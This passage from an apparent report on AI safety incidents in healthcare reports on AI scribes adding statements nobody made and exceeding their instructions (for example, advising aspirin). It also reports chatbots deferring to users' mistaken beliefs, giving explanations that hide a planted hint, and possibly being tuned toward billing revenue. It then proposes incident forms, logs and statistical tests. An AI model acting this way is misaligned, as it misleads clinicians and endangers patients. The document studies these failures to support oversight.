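A language model writes text that is likely to follow the text before it. If notes about a certain kind of visit usually mention counselling, the model may record counselling that nobody gave. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot found one draft with advice on substance abuse that the clinician had not discussed, and another with a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

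Taylor's figures suggest that an invention is more likely to be dangerous than an omission. Physicians rated 9 of the 41 inventions (22%) as potentially serious, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions (11%), although these numbers are small.

Counting inventions by sentence can make them look rarer than they are. The VA's inspectors cited a 1.5% rate, which appears to come from a study of 12,999 sentences described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If inventions were spread evenly at that rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

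The physician who was in the room can recognise invented content, and a recording can prove that nobody said it, so one report is enough to establish the error. But the next doctor who opens the chart can't tell a false diagnosis of diabetes from a real one from the chart alone.

Invented reasons are much harder to spot. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis usually explains it, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the answer is correct.

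In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

In practice, the hint might be a referral letter that says "probably migraine". The chatbot agrees and cites the patient's age and sensitivity to light, but its answer doesn't show that the letter may have determined the diagnosis. A physician who checks the cited reasons will find them true and medically sensible, and will have no cause to file a report.

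Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, looked for invented reasons in a different way. They asked six models to answer 150 questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer, then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

This probably exaggerates the problem. If a patient has a fever, a cough and an abnormal chest X-ray, pneumonia would still be the likely diagnosis without the cough, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the cough. Easy questions may contain more of these overlapping clues, which could help explain why the cited concepts seemed to matter less for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). The experiment with hints is more convincing because the researchers knew what they had added to change the answer.

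Invented reasons also weaken a safeguard in US device law. Decision support software can be exempt from the FDA's device rules partly because clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. If the stated basis isn't the real one, their review protects patients less than lawmakers assumed.

### Optimising a proxy

Developers often cannot measure what they want directly, so they train an algorithm on something easier to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues described a well-known medical example in *Science* in 2019. Health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their needs warranted.

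A nurse in the programme would have seen a list of patients who really were sick, but the algorithm had left equally sick patients off it. The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with health records across many patients.

AI scribes could develop a similar problem. Clinicians want accurate notes, but a hospital may decide whether to buy a scribe partly based on how much more the scribe lets it bill. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* describes a shift in marketing from saving doctors' time to raising revenue. Abridge advertises on its *Ambient AI for Revenue Cycle* page that its product "protects revenue", though it also promises that every billing code can be traced to the conversation. If a vendor adjusted its scribe to increase billing, the notes could drift towards whatever supports a higher charge.

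There is decent evidence that billing rises slightly when physicians adopt AI scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in billing between 698 physicians who adopted a scribe and 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price physicians' work, per visit. They billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year, partly because they saw 0.8 more patients a week. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. The researchers could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more complex care than the patient received).

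Larger estimates are less reliable. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But the analysis had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and scribes became common only towards the end of the period. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system gained $1,004 per provider each month, about four times the San Francisco figure.

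Insurers and hospitals both have money at stake in how people interpret these increases. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, describes an insurers' study that puts the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to sicker patients and changed coding rules. The changed rules are a good point, but the association's main figure for sicker patients, a 5% rise in a standard hospital measure, is less relevant to scribes in outpatient clinics.

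Comparing the bill with the care is more informative. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of maternity care in which many patients were coded as having a serious anaemia but never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The mismatch contributed to about $22 million in extra spending over two years. But a mismatch does not show whether software or a person chose the code.

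None of this proves that any scribe favours revenue over accuracy. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to study how scribes affect diagnoses, billing and spending, which may provide better evidence.

A physician might notice that an AI scribe's draft note says "acute blood loss anaemia" when the spoken words were "slightly anaemic". One report could show that the note overstated the patient's condition, but it would take many to show that the scribe's errors tend to raise the bill. If 35 of 40 wrong diagnoses supported a higher charge, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

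### Changed behaviour after an update

A vendor can replace the model behind a tool, or rewrite its instructions, without changing anything on the user's screen. Ping and colleagues chose models they could run themselves partly because commercial ones may change without notice. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent software updates may change a tool's risks and make consistent errors harder to identify.

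Further training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Google's MedGemma shares a base model with Gemma but has extra medical training. When simulated patients insisted on a wrong belief close to the correct diagnosis, Gemma changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations and MedGemma in 48.3%.

That change was an improvement, but training can also make sycophancy worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compared models before and after training for warmth. A vendor that made its chatbot friendlier might therefore also make it more likely to agree with a physician's mistake. Chen and colleagues mention that OpenAI acknowledged a sycophancy problem with GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. These examples show that updates can change how sycophantic a model is, but not how often updates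 have affected patients.

Someone who uses a tool every day may notice a large change, such as a scribe that stops recording doses. Smaller changes are easy to miss. Suppose an update raises the number of misheard doses from five to 50 in every 10,000 notes. A physician who writes 400 notes a month would go from one error every five months to two a month, and might put the increase down to bad luck. A hospital with 50 such physicians would go from ten errors a month to 100. If enough of them reported the errors, the safety team could see the jump and ask the vendor what had changed.

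### An agent that exceeds its instructions

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as placing an order or sending a message, instead of only drafting text for someone to approve. It might do more than its user asked because the request was vague, or because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits. For example, a nurse might ask an agent to prepare refill requests for a physician to approve, but the agent might send them straight to the pharmacy.

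The analyses of FDA, Veterans Affairs and Pennsylvania reports discussed earlier do not describe a case like this. That is weak evidence about how often such cases happen, because many of the reports are several years old and staff rarely identify AI's role.

Scribes have produced milder versions of the problem. One draft at UC Davis included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology note that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after the patient had talked about previous cancer care. A clinician could delete the advice in both cases, but if the software had been able to place orders, it might have prescribed the aspirin.

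Staff are fairly likely to notice when an agent acts without permission. A pharmacist may call about an order that nobody remembers placing, or a patient may answer a message that their nurse never wrote. One report can be enough to establish what happened if the hospital has kept both the nurse's request to the agent and the agent's log. But if the record shows only the nurse's name, the safety team may conclude that the nurse placed the order by mistake.

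### What users can see

| How the failure shows | Failure | What a clinician may notice | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single case | Invented content | A statement nobody made | The recording of the visit |
| In a single case | An agent exceeds its instructions | An order or message nobody requested | The request and the agent's log |
| Only across many cases | Optimising a proxy | An overstated diagnosis, or nothing | Errors that mostly favour the proxy |
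| Only across many cases | Changed behaviour after an update | More errors than usual | A jump that matches the vendor's update date |
| Usually invisible to the user | Agreeing with a mistaken user | A chatbot that seems to correct itself | The same question without the user's belief |
| Usually invisible to the user | Invented reasons | A sensible explanation | The same question without the suspected influence |

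Which group a failure falls into depends on who is looking. A colleague who reads the whole conversation may spot sycophancy in a single case, while a doctor who was not at the visit may be unable to recognise invented content. Automation bias can also lead users to miss errors they could have seen.

A lack of reports therefore doesn't rule out sycophancy or invented reasons. Hospitals need to test for both, for example by giving a chatbot the same case with and without a physician's wrong guess.

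### Does the word "alignment" add anything?

A sceptic could argue that hospitals already have names for all these errors. A dangerous dose is a medication error and a false diagnosis is a documentation error, whatever happened inside the software. Researchers can avoid implying that software has wishes, as the word "alignment" may seem to do, if they define failures by the model's output alone. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, define sycophancy as output that affirms what the user believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

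The sceptic is right that some safeguards work regardless of what caused the error. In the constructed methotrexate case, a model recommended a dangerous daily dose listed on the patient's pill bottle. Mui and colleagues propose an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a review by a pharmacist. Either could stop the error, whether the model deferred to the bottle or missed the danger.

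The vendor's remedy, however, depends on the cause. If a model lacks a fact, the obvious fix is to supply it. Ping and colleagues tried this by putting the correct answer in the model's instructions. When the user's false claim came with the original question, the odds of sycophancy were 4.9 times as high without the correct answer as with it. The fix helped less when the user challenged an answer the model had already got right, where the odds were 2.3 times as high without it. Even with the correct answer in their instructions, models gave in to 6.3% of these challenges.

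Chen and colleagues had more success with remedies aimed at sycophancy itself. They told the models that they could refuse a request and reminded them to recall the facts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had complied with every false request, then refused 94% of them and correctly explained why. They also trained two models on 300 examples of refusing false requests about drugs. After training, one of the two, GPT-4o-mini, rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs, up from 12.

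Both models also improved on false requests about singers, writers and geography, which the training had not covered. This suggests that the errors shared a cause, because training on drugs would not have helped with singers if each false answer had come from a separate gap in knowledge. After training, however, GPT-4o-mini turned down five of 20 legitimate requests, and the other model turned down eight.

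The same tendency can recur at every hospital that uses the model, but this is a weak argument for the label because it is just as true of an AI scribe that mishears numbers. It is a good reason to share reports of all AI errors.

The label is most useful for deciding what to test next. After a misheard number, investigators should test other numbers that sound alike. If a chatbot deferred to a pill bottle, they should test other sources it might defer to too readily, such as a referral letter or a senior physician. The nurse or physician who files the report only needs to describe what happened, not label it, because the investigators can work out the cause.

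### Why one report seldom establishes the cause

The same output can have several causes. The UC Davis draft, for example, contained advice on substance abuse that nobody had discussed. The scribe may have added it because similar notes often contain such advice, or because it misinterpreted something the patient said. If the vendor had adjusted the scribe to increase billing, the advice could also be there because it supports a higher charge. The physician's report would look the same in each case.

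Expert reviewers may not be able to separate the causes either. Two clinicians classified Mui and colleagues' five cases and agreed on all 20 judgements. But they attributed the methotrexate case to both deference and a missed hazard, and their agreement does not show which mattered more.

Investigators could test whether the model deferred to the bottle's label or missed the danger of the daily dose by running the case 20 times with the label and 20 times without it. If the model questioned the dose in 18 runs without the label but only 4 with it, deference would be the likely cause. If it rarely questioned the dose in either version, it probably missed the danger.

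A model can give different answers to the same question, so tests need repeating. Manoranjan and colleagues ran each conversation five times, and Ping and colleagues repeated each condition ten times. A vendor that tries a reported case once and gets a safe answer has not shown that the report was wrong.

Hospitals may struggle to run such experiments themselves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that scribes' underlying algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders must judge them by their output. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the event. Asking the chatbot why it made the mistake helps little, because its explanation may be invented too.

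Investigating an error depends on details that can disappear within days, such as the exact question, the full answer and the software version. Sometimes only the person who noticed the error can save them.

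## What should a report record, and how should it be reviewed?

To find out why an AI tool failed, an investigator needs the exact input, the full output, the software version and an account of what the user did next. The clinician who saw the failure may have half a minute before the next patient. Few clinicians will finish a form that covers everything the investigator needs, but a very short one leaves the investigator with too little information. Hospitals can avoid much of this problem by asking clinicians only for what they alone know and getting the rest from the software or during the investigation.

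### What each extra question costs

AHRQ has faced this trade-off with ordinary safety reports. Its Common Formats are standard definitions and questions that let Patient Safety Organizations compare similar events from different hospitals. AHRQ made the current hospital format smaller than the previous one "to reduce reporting burden" (AHRQ, 2024). According to CHPSO (2019), a Californian Patient Safety Organization, the format now has a core set of data for the national database and a supplemental set for local use.

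Staff may also skip questions that are on the form. The previous hospital format had questions about whether health IT had played a part in an event. *Health IT PSO Analysis Final Report* (2014) examined the answers at two Patient Safety Organizations, ECRI and UHC. Only 4% of the events in ECRI's database had a response, compared with about half at UHC. Health Data Management's *Challenges Remain for Using Common Formats to Understand Adverse Events* reports that more than half of the health IT events were in the "other" category, which made the clinical problem hard to determine. Staff could skip a question about AI just as often, because many nurses would not know the answer.

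The Common Formats do not appear to have a question about AI. The hospital format dates from May 2017, according to AHRQ's *Common Formats for Reporting on Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2017). AHRQ's later overview lists modules for falls, medication, surgery and other events, but none for AI. A hospital could report an AI error in the device module, which covers health IT.

AHRQ's format for diagnostic errors (2022) comes a little closer. The 15-page format mentions clinical decision support as one kind of health IT that can contribute to problems with laboratory tests and imaging. A hospital could therefore record that software contributed to a missed haemorrhage, but the format has no field for whether the software used AI, or for its product name and version. Those details can only go in the optional narrative at the end.

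Templates designed for AI incidents have the opposite problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares three of them, none specific to healthcare. The template from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes technical documents such as model cards and datasheets. The one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has detailed categories for causes, such as overreliance and human error. The European Commission's template starts with simpler questions, including "What went wrong with the system?", and leaves the definitive cause to a final report.

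The Commission's staged approach suits hospitals best. A nurse can describe what went wrong with a sepsis alert but cannot supply a datasheet, and probably should not choose between "overreliance" and "human error" before anyone has investigated. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. A short form therefore works only if someone has time to follow it up.

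### Dividing the work

| Who records it | What they record |
|---|---|
| Clinician | What happened, what the output should have been, how they noticed and what they did |
| Software | Time, user, patient, tool, version, settings, input, output and any edits |
| Investigator | Where the error arose, similar events, potential harm, likely cause and corrective action |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a longer list of items for AI incident reports, including the affected patient group, whether the error has recurred and, where possible, a denominator. These are useful, but the clinician rarely knows them. For the denominator, the hospital can use its own records to count how often staff used the tool.

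Software can collect some of the information for a report automatically. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard for recording each run of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and other system details, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, intermediate steps, outputs, outcomes and user feedback. The software creates the record when the model starts, and clinicians can add feedback later.

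A model's inputs can explain why its output was falsely reassuring. Noori and colleagues studied a model that warned of circulatory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the latest laboratory measurement was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model seems to have relied partly on recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. A nurse who saw the low score could not have known this, but an investigator could have suspected it from a log showing the age of each result.

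A report should also record the AI's settings, especially the hidden instructions that a vendor gives a language model. In Mui and colleagues' methotrexate case, an investigator who had only the physician's question and the model's answer would not know that the model had failed to follow its instructions.

Logs still cannot replace the clinician's account. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that automatic logs may lack clinical context and be hard to interpret. In the insulin case, the log would show that the scribe wrote "40 units" and the physician changed it to "14", but not whether the physician was correcting an error or lowering the patient's dose. The physician could explain this in one sentence.

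People also notice failures that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Saving the evidence

Investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI error because a model can answer the same question differently each time. At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that read patients' records to help report on the quality of sepsis care. The software ran each question several times. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but at least one differed for 16.4% of the combinations of patient and question. At least one answer differed for 36.6% of patients when the question was whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital.

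Suppose a scribe wrongly writes "40" as the dose in 30% of replays of the same recording. A vendor that replays it once has a 70% chance of getting the correct dose. If the vendor replays it ten times, the chance of seeing no error falls below 3%.

Replaying an incident is less useful once the vendor has changed the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that reports name the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a change log for every new version. For severe incidents, it suggests investigators may need access to the same version in the same software environment. A hospital could require this access in its contract, although a vendor may be reluctant to keep old versions running.

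The simplest way to save the evidence would be a "report" button that immediately stores the draft, the input, and the tool's version and settings. If the tool has no report button, the clinician can attach a screenshot or the full chatbot conversation to the hospital's incident form. A summary of the conversation is a poor substitute because it may leave out the sentence in which the user suggested the wrong answer.

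### Patient privacy

Saved prompts can reveal a lot about a patient. The methotrexate prompt contains the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, medication and test results. Noori and colleagues call for the same safeguards as for other health records, including limits on who can open the logs and a record of everyone who does. They also suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, so that data can leak from fewer places. This would not work for an AI scribe's draft if the reference led to the finished note, because the investigator would see the corrected dose of 14 units and no sign of the error.

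Removing names does not guarantee privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to protect. Audio is even harder to anonymise because a voice can identify someone. A recording of a visit may also include a relative, or something the patient would not want an investigator to hear.

Hospitals could keep all recordings for a short, fixed period and save only the relevant part when somebody reports an error. A clinic that records 10,000 visits of 15 minutes each month produces 2,500 hours of audio. If it received 50 reports and kept two minutes for each, it would retain less than two hours. Two minutes should usually be enough to show, for example, whether a patient said "fourteen" and then corrected herself. Errors discovered after the deletion date would still be hard to check.

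### The AI Morbidity and Mortality framework

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct cases that went badly and look for ways to prevent a recurrence. Mui and colleagues adapt this practice to AI. Their process has five steps: someone detects the event, staff fill in a standard form, the hospital preserves the evidence, a group from several disciplines reviews the case, and the hospital tracks the corrective action.

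The clinician's form has 12 fields:

- case title, report source and setting;
- AI tool, user's role and clinical context;
- prompt or input, and the model's output;
- expected safe output, observed failure and potential harm;
- supporting literature, such as a guideline that shows why the output was unsafe.

Filling in every field is too much for a physician who has just corrected a near miss. Software could fill in the setting, tool, role, input and output. The investigator should find the supporting literature, because few physicians will look up a reference between patients. The "expected safe output" is the most valuable field to keep, since a reviewer may not otherwise know what was wrong.

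Ten more fields for investigators cover who owns the tool, whether the hospital had approved it for this use, which version and settings were active, where the data came from, and whether monitoring should have caught the problem. The review continues even if logs are missing, and Mui and colleagues advise reviewers to record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness that the hospital needs to fix.

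Reviewers then classify the event in four steps. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI or the surrounding workflow produced the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the remedy. This is how the methotrexate case looks:

| Step | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The outside records gave no schedule, and the patient's pill bottle said to take the drug daily |
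| Mechanism | The model deferred to the bottle and failed to recognise the danger of daily dosing |
| Clinical pathway | An inappropriate recommendation that could have caused severe harm if the physician had accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on dosing frequency, verification of the medication history, a warning when outside records are incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar refills |

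The sequence lets a hospital act on a problem before it knows the cause. Mui and colleagues also want every corrective action to have an owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan, although their worked example does not include them.

There is little evidence for the framework. Two clinicians made four judgements about each of five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20. Their initials match those of Paulius Mui and Sanjay Basu, two of the framework's four authors. The cases were also easy to classify, because each had a complete prompt, a complete output and an obvious failure. The classifications are short descriptions, not choices from a fixed list, and the paper does not explain how similar two descriptions had to be to count as agreement.

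Twenty judgements are also too few to show that reviewers will nearly always agree. Even if the judgements were independent, reviewers with a true agreement rate of 86% would agree on all 20 about one time in 20. The test shows that two people who know the framework can use it on tidy cases, but not that other reviewers would agree or that the reviews would prevent errors. Mui and colleagues call for testing in real institutions.

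They also recommend that the reviewing body be independent of AI developers and vendors. This goes further than Duke Health's process, in which the people responsible for a tool help investigate it, although Duke's clinical reviewers make their own determination.

### Classifying the error itself

Hose, Handley, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health and colleagues present a simpler system in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (2025). The system divides errors into those in the AI's input and those in its output, with specific types under each.

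Hose and colleagues first applied it to chatbots' answers to 27 medical questions from patients. They found 45 errors, of which 42% were omissions, and rated about a quarter as highly significant. They then tested an AI scribe on 11 simulated visits and found 66 errors, an average of six per visit, of which 83% were omissions. None of the scribe's errors was highly significant, but 45% were moderately significant.

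This classification is better suited to counting errors than to fixing them. A hospital could use it to find that one scribe leaves out far more than another, which would be harder with the four-step sequence. But staff cannot tell from a label such as "omission" whether to change the software, the workflow or the training. A hospital could give every report a quick label and use the four steps for cases that deserve a full review.

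Like Mui and colleagues, the researchers tested their own system. They conclude that it is useful for categorising output errors, so its input categories still need a proper test.

### A completed report for the insulin error

The report below shows how the three parts could fit together. All the details beyond the original insulin case are invented.

| Recorded by | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
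| Physician | What happened? | Draft gave 40 units of insulin at night. |
| Physician | What should the output have been? | 14 units, as the patient said. |
| Physician | How did you notice? | I know her usual dose. |
| Physician | What did you do? | Corrected it before signing. |
| Software | Time and setting | 12 May 2026, 10:42, family practice |
| Software | Patient and user | Record numbers, visible only to reviewers |
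| Software | Tool and version | Ambient scribe 5.1, with a speech model installed on 3 May |
| Software | Settings | English, standard visit template, no interpreter |
| Software | Input | Two minutes of the recording |
| Software | Transcript | "forty units at night" |
| Software | Output | "Insulin 40 units nightly" |
| Software | Edit | "40" changed to "14" at 10:51 |
| Investigator | Type of event | Near miss, wrong medication dose |
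| Investigator | Potential harm | Dangerously low blood sugar if another clinician had ordered 40 units |
| Investigator | Approved use? | Yes |
| Investigator | Similar events | Two comments since 3 May about "thirteen" and "thirty" |
| Investigator | Replay | "40" in 6 of 20 replays on version 5.1 |
| Investigator | Trigger | A spoken dose that sounds like another number |
| Investigator | Mechanism | The speech model misheard the number, and nothing compared it with the medication list |
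| Investigator | Clinical pathway | A wrong dose in a draft note, which could have led to a wrong order |
| Investigator | Corrective action | Warn users now; highlight doses that differ from the medication list; ask the vendor to test similar-sounding numbers |
| Investigator | Owner and deadline | The scribe's clinical owner, 26 May, with a repeat test on 9 June |
| Investigator | Missing information | The vendor did not supply the speech model's confidence in "forty" |

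The physician types 23 words. The transcript is particularly helpful to the investigator because many scribes transcribe speech and then summarise the transcript. If the transcript had contained "fourteen", the error would have come from the summary step, and testing the speech model on similar-sounding numbers would waste time.

The dates are also useful because they show that all three errors came after the new speech model, which gives the vendor an obvious place to start. Reports in the FDA's database often lack the date of the event, so a reader might never see such a connection.

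### Three questions about the cause

The report so far shows where the error arose, but not always whether the failure was alignment-relevant. The three questions below are the author's own proposal, based on experiments on sycophancy, and nobody has tested them on real incident reports. An investigator should answer them with a test copy of the tool, running each version of the input about 20 times.

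1. Does the error recur when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning? A random slip should be rare in both versions. In the methotrexate case, the investigator could replace "as printed on her pill bottle" with "according to the label".
2. Does the error change when someone changes the suspected influence? The investigator could make the bottle say "twice daily". If the model then recommends a refill at twice a day, it is probably following the bottle.
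3. Do repeated errors favour the same thing, such as the user's opinion or a higher bill? The test must include cases in which agreeing with the user is correct. Otherwise every error will be an agreement, even if the model has no tendency to agree.

| Recurs when reworded? | Changes with the suspected influence? | Errors favour the same thing? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Random slip |
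| Yes | No | No | Consistent fault, such as a gap in knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alignment-relevant failure |

Real answers will often be less clear-cut. For example, the insulin error might recur in 6 of 20 replays of the original recording but disappear when the speaker says "one four" instead of "fourteen". That would suggest a problem with the sound of one word. If the scribe also sometimes turns "forty" into "fourteen", and neither mistake affects the bill, there is little reason to suspect anything beyond mishearing.

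Three yeses would not prove deference either. A model that lacks information on how often patients take methotrexate might follow the instructions on the bottle because it has nothing else to go on. To check, the investigator can ask the model how often people take the drug for arthritis, without mentioning the patient. If it reliably answers "weekly" but still recommends the daily dose on the bottle, deference is a much better explanation than missing information.

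## How can a few uneven reports give an early warning?

An investigation can explain why an AI scribe mistranscribed one dose, but a safety team has to analyse many reports together to find out whether the scribe is getting worse or fails some patients more often than others. Reports about AI are scarce and uneven because a few clinicians report often and most never do. Statistical methods, some borrowed from drug safety, can still detect some problems early if the team also has information from outside the reports.

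### Why raw counts mislead

The number of reports about a tool depends on how often staff use it, how often it errs and how often somebody reports an error. Two very different scribes can therefore produce the same count:

| | Uses | Error rate | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Scribe B | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 5% | 10 |

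Scribe B makes errors 20 times as often as scribe A, but each has ten reports. A change in the number of reports doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the error rate either. If a training session doubles the share of scribe A's errors that users report, the count will rise from ten to 20 even though the scribe hasn't changed. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page says that device reports are not meant for tracking changes in event rates or comparing devices.

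### What a lack of reports can rule out

Even if a safety team has received no reports about a tool, it can still estimate an upper limit on the tool's error rate. If the tool is used N times with an error rate of p, and each error has a chance r of being reported, the team should expect N × p × r reports. If errors and reports occur independently, the chance of receiving none is about exp(−N × p × r), which falls to 5% when N × p × r is 3. A higher error rate would probably have produced at least one report, so the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 3/(N × r).

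For 100,000 uses and a 1% chance of a report, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The tool could have made 300 errors without anyone reporting one. The limit depends heavily on r:

| Share of errors reported | Highest error rate compatible with no reports | Errors in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 30 |
| 2% | 0.15% | 150 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 300 |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1,500 |

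The 2% row is close to the worked example, in which staff reported 21 of 1,000 errors. The 0.2% row fits a model running unseen in the health record, where staff might report only two of 1,000 errors. For the many AI devices with no reports in the FDA's database, nobody knows r, and often nobody outside the company knows N either. If clinicians cannot notice a certain kind of error, r is zero for that error, and a lack of reports is no evidence that it is rare, however much the device is used.

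### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem because their databases don't show how many people took a drug. One of their solutions is disproportionality analysis, which compares what the reports are about instead of how many there are. Applied to scribes, it might look like this:

| | Reports of wrong doses | Other reports | Total | Share about doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
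| Scribe C | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| All other scribes | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, here 30%/10% = 3. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of drug reports, counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and two statistical checks suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation. Scribe C would meet all these criteria. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, is about 14, well above the threshold of 4. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 5.2, which excludes 1, as the study also requires.

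The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how much people use scribe C or how willing they are to report in general. If scribe C's users reported every kind of error five times as often, both of its numbers would rise fivefold and the ratio would still be 3.

But a scribe that is equally bad at everything would have a ratio of 1. The ratio can also rise when a tool improves. Suppose the vendor of scribe C fixes its formatting, and the other reports fall from 28 to 8. Wrong doses now make up 12 of 20 reports, and the ratio doubles to 6 even though the scribe gets no more doses wrong. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* cautions that the method can only suggest what to investigate and cannot estimate the real risk or establish a cause.

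Chance also causes more false alarms when a team checks many combinations of tool and error. A database with 20 tools and ten types of error has 200 ratios, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about ten of them even if nothing was wrong. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* uses the standard remedy, a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

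### Testing as each report arrives

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect harm to particular groups of people by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of use. If patients who need an interpreter account for 20% of visits but 60% of reports about an AI scribe, something may be going wrong in those visits.

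A safety team would want to check this after every report instead of waiting for the end of the year. Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for repeated checks. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, so a team that ran a test with a 5% false alarm rate after every report would have a much higher rate overall. Dai and Gradu's team uses sequential tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the safety team checks.

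One of these tests works like a bet. Suppose the team wants to know whether interpreter visits account for more than 1.75 times their share of reports, here more than 35%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report. In a simplified version, the gambler's money grows by 65% if the report concerns an interpreter visit and shrinks by 35% if it doesn't. If interpreter visits account for 35% of reports or less, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore check the balance after every report and raise an alarm at $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

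If 15 of the first 25 reports concern interpreter visits, the balance reaches about $25 and the alarm goes off. To watch ten groups at once, the team would raise the threshold for each group to $200. Reaching it at the same 60% share would take a little over 40 reports, so watching ten groups instead of one requires fewer than 20 extra reports. The published version of the test is more efficient because it changes the size of the bet as evidence comes in.

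An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented in the reports. To conclude that the group also experiences more errors, the team has to assume something about how often the group reports them. Dai and colleagues call the factor in the test β (here 1.75) and assume that the group files at most b times the average number of reports per error. The group's relative risk, meaning its error rate divided by the average for everyone, must then be at least β/b.

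In the example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. For the scribe, this would mean that errors are at least 40% more common in interpreter visits than in the average visit. Because the average includes interpreter visits, the difference from the other 80% of visits is larger, at least 56%.

The conclusion depends on the value of b, which the team cannot work out from the reports. If the hospital has asked staff to watch for interpreter problems and they now report them twice as readily, b is 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the alarm is compatible with no extra risk. Underreporting is also plausible, because a physician who relies on an interpreter may notice fewer of the scribe's errors. If errors were 1.4 times as common in these visits but half as likely to lead to a report, interpreter visits would account for only 0.7 times their expected share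 of reports, and the test would probably never raise an alarm.

The test has other requirements:

- The hospital must know each group's share of use, and each report must show which groups it belongs to.
- The team must choose the groups in advance.
- In the basic version, reports must be independent of each other and the mix must be stable over time, although the researchers explain how to relax this.

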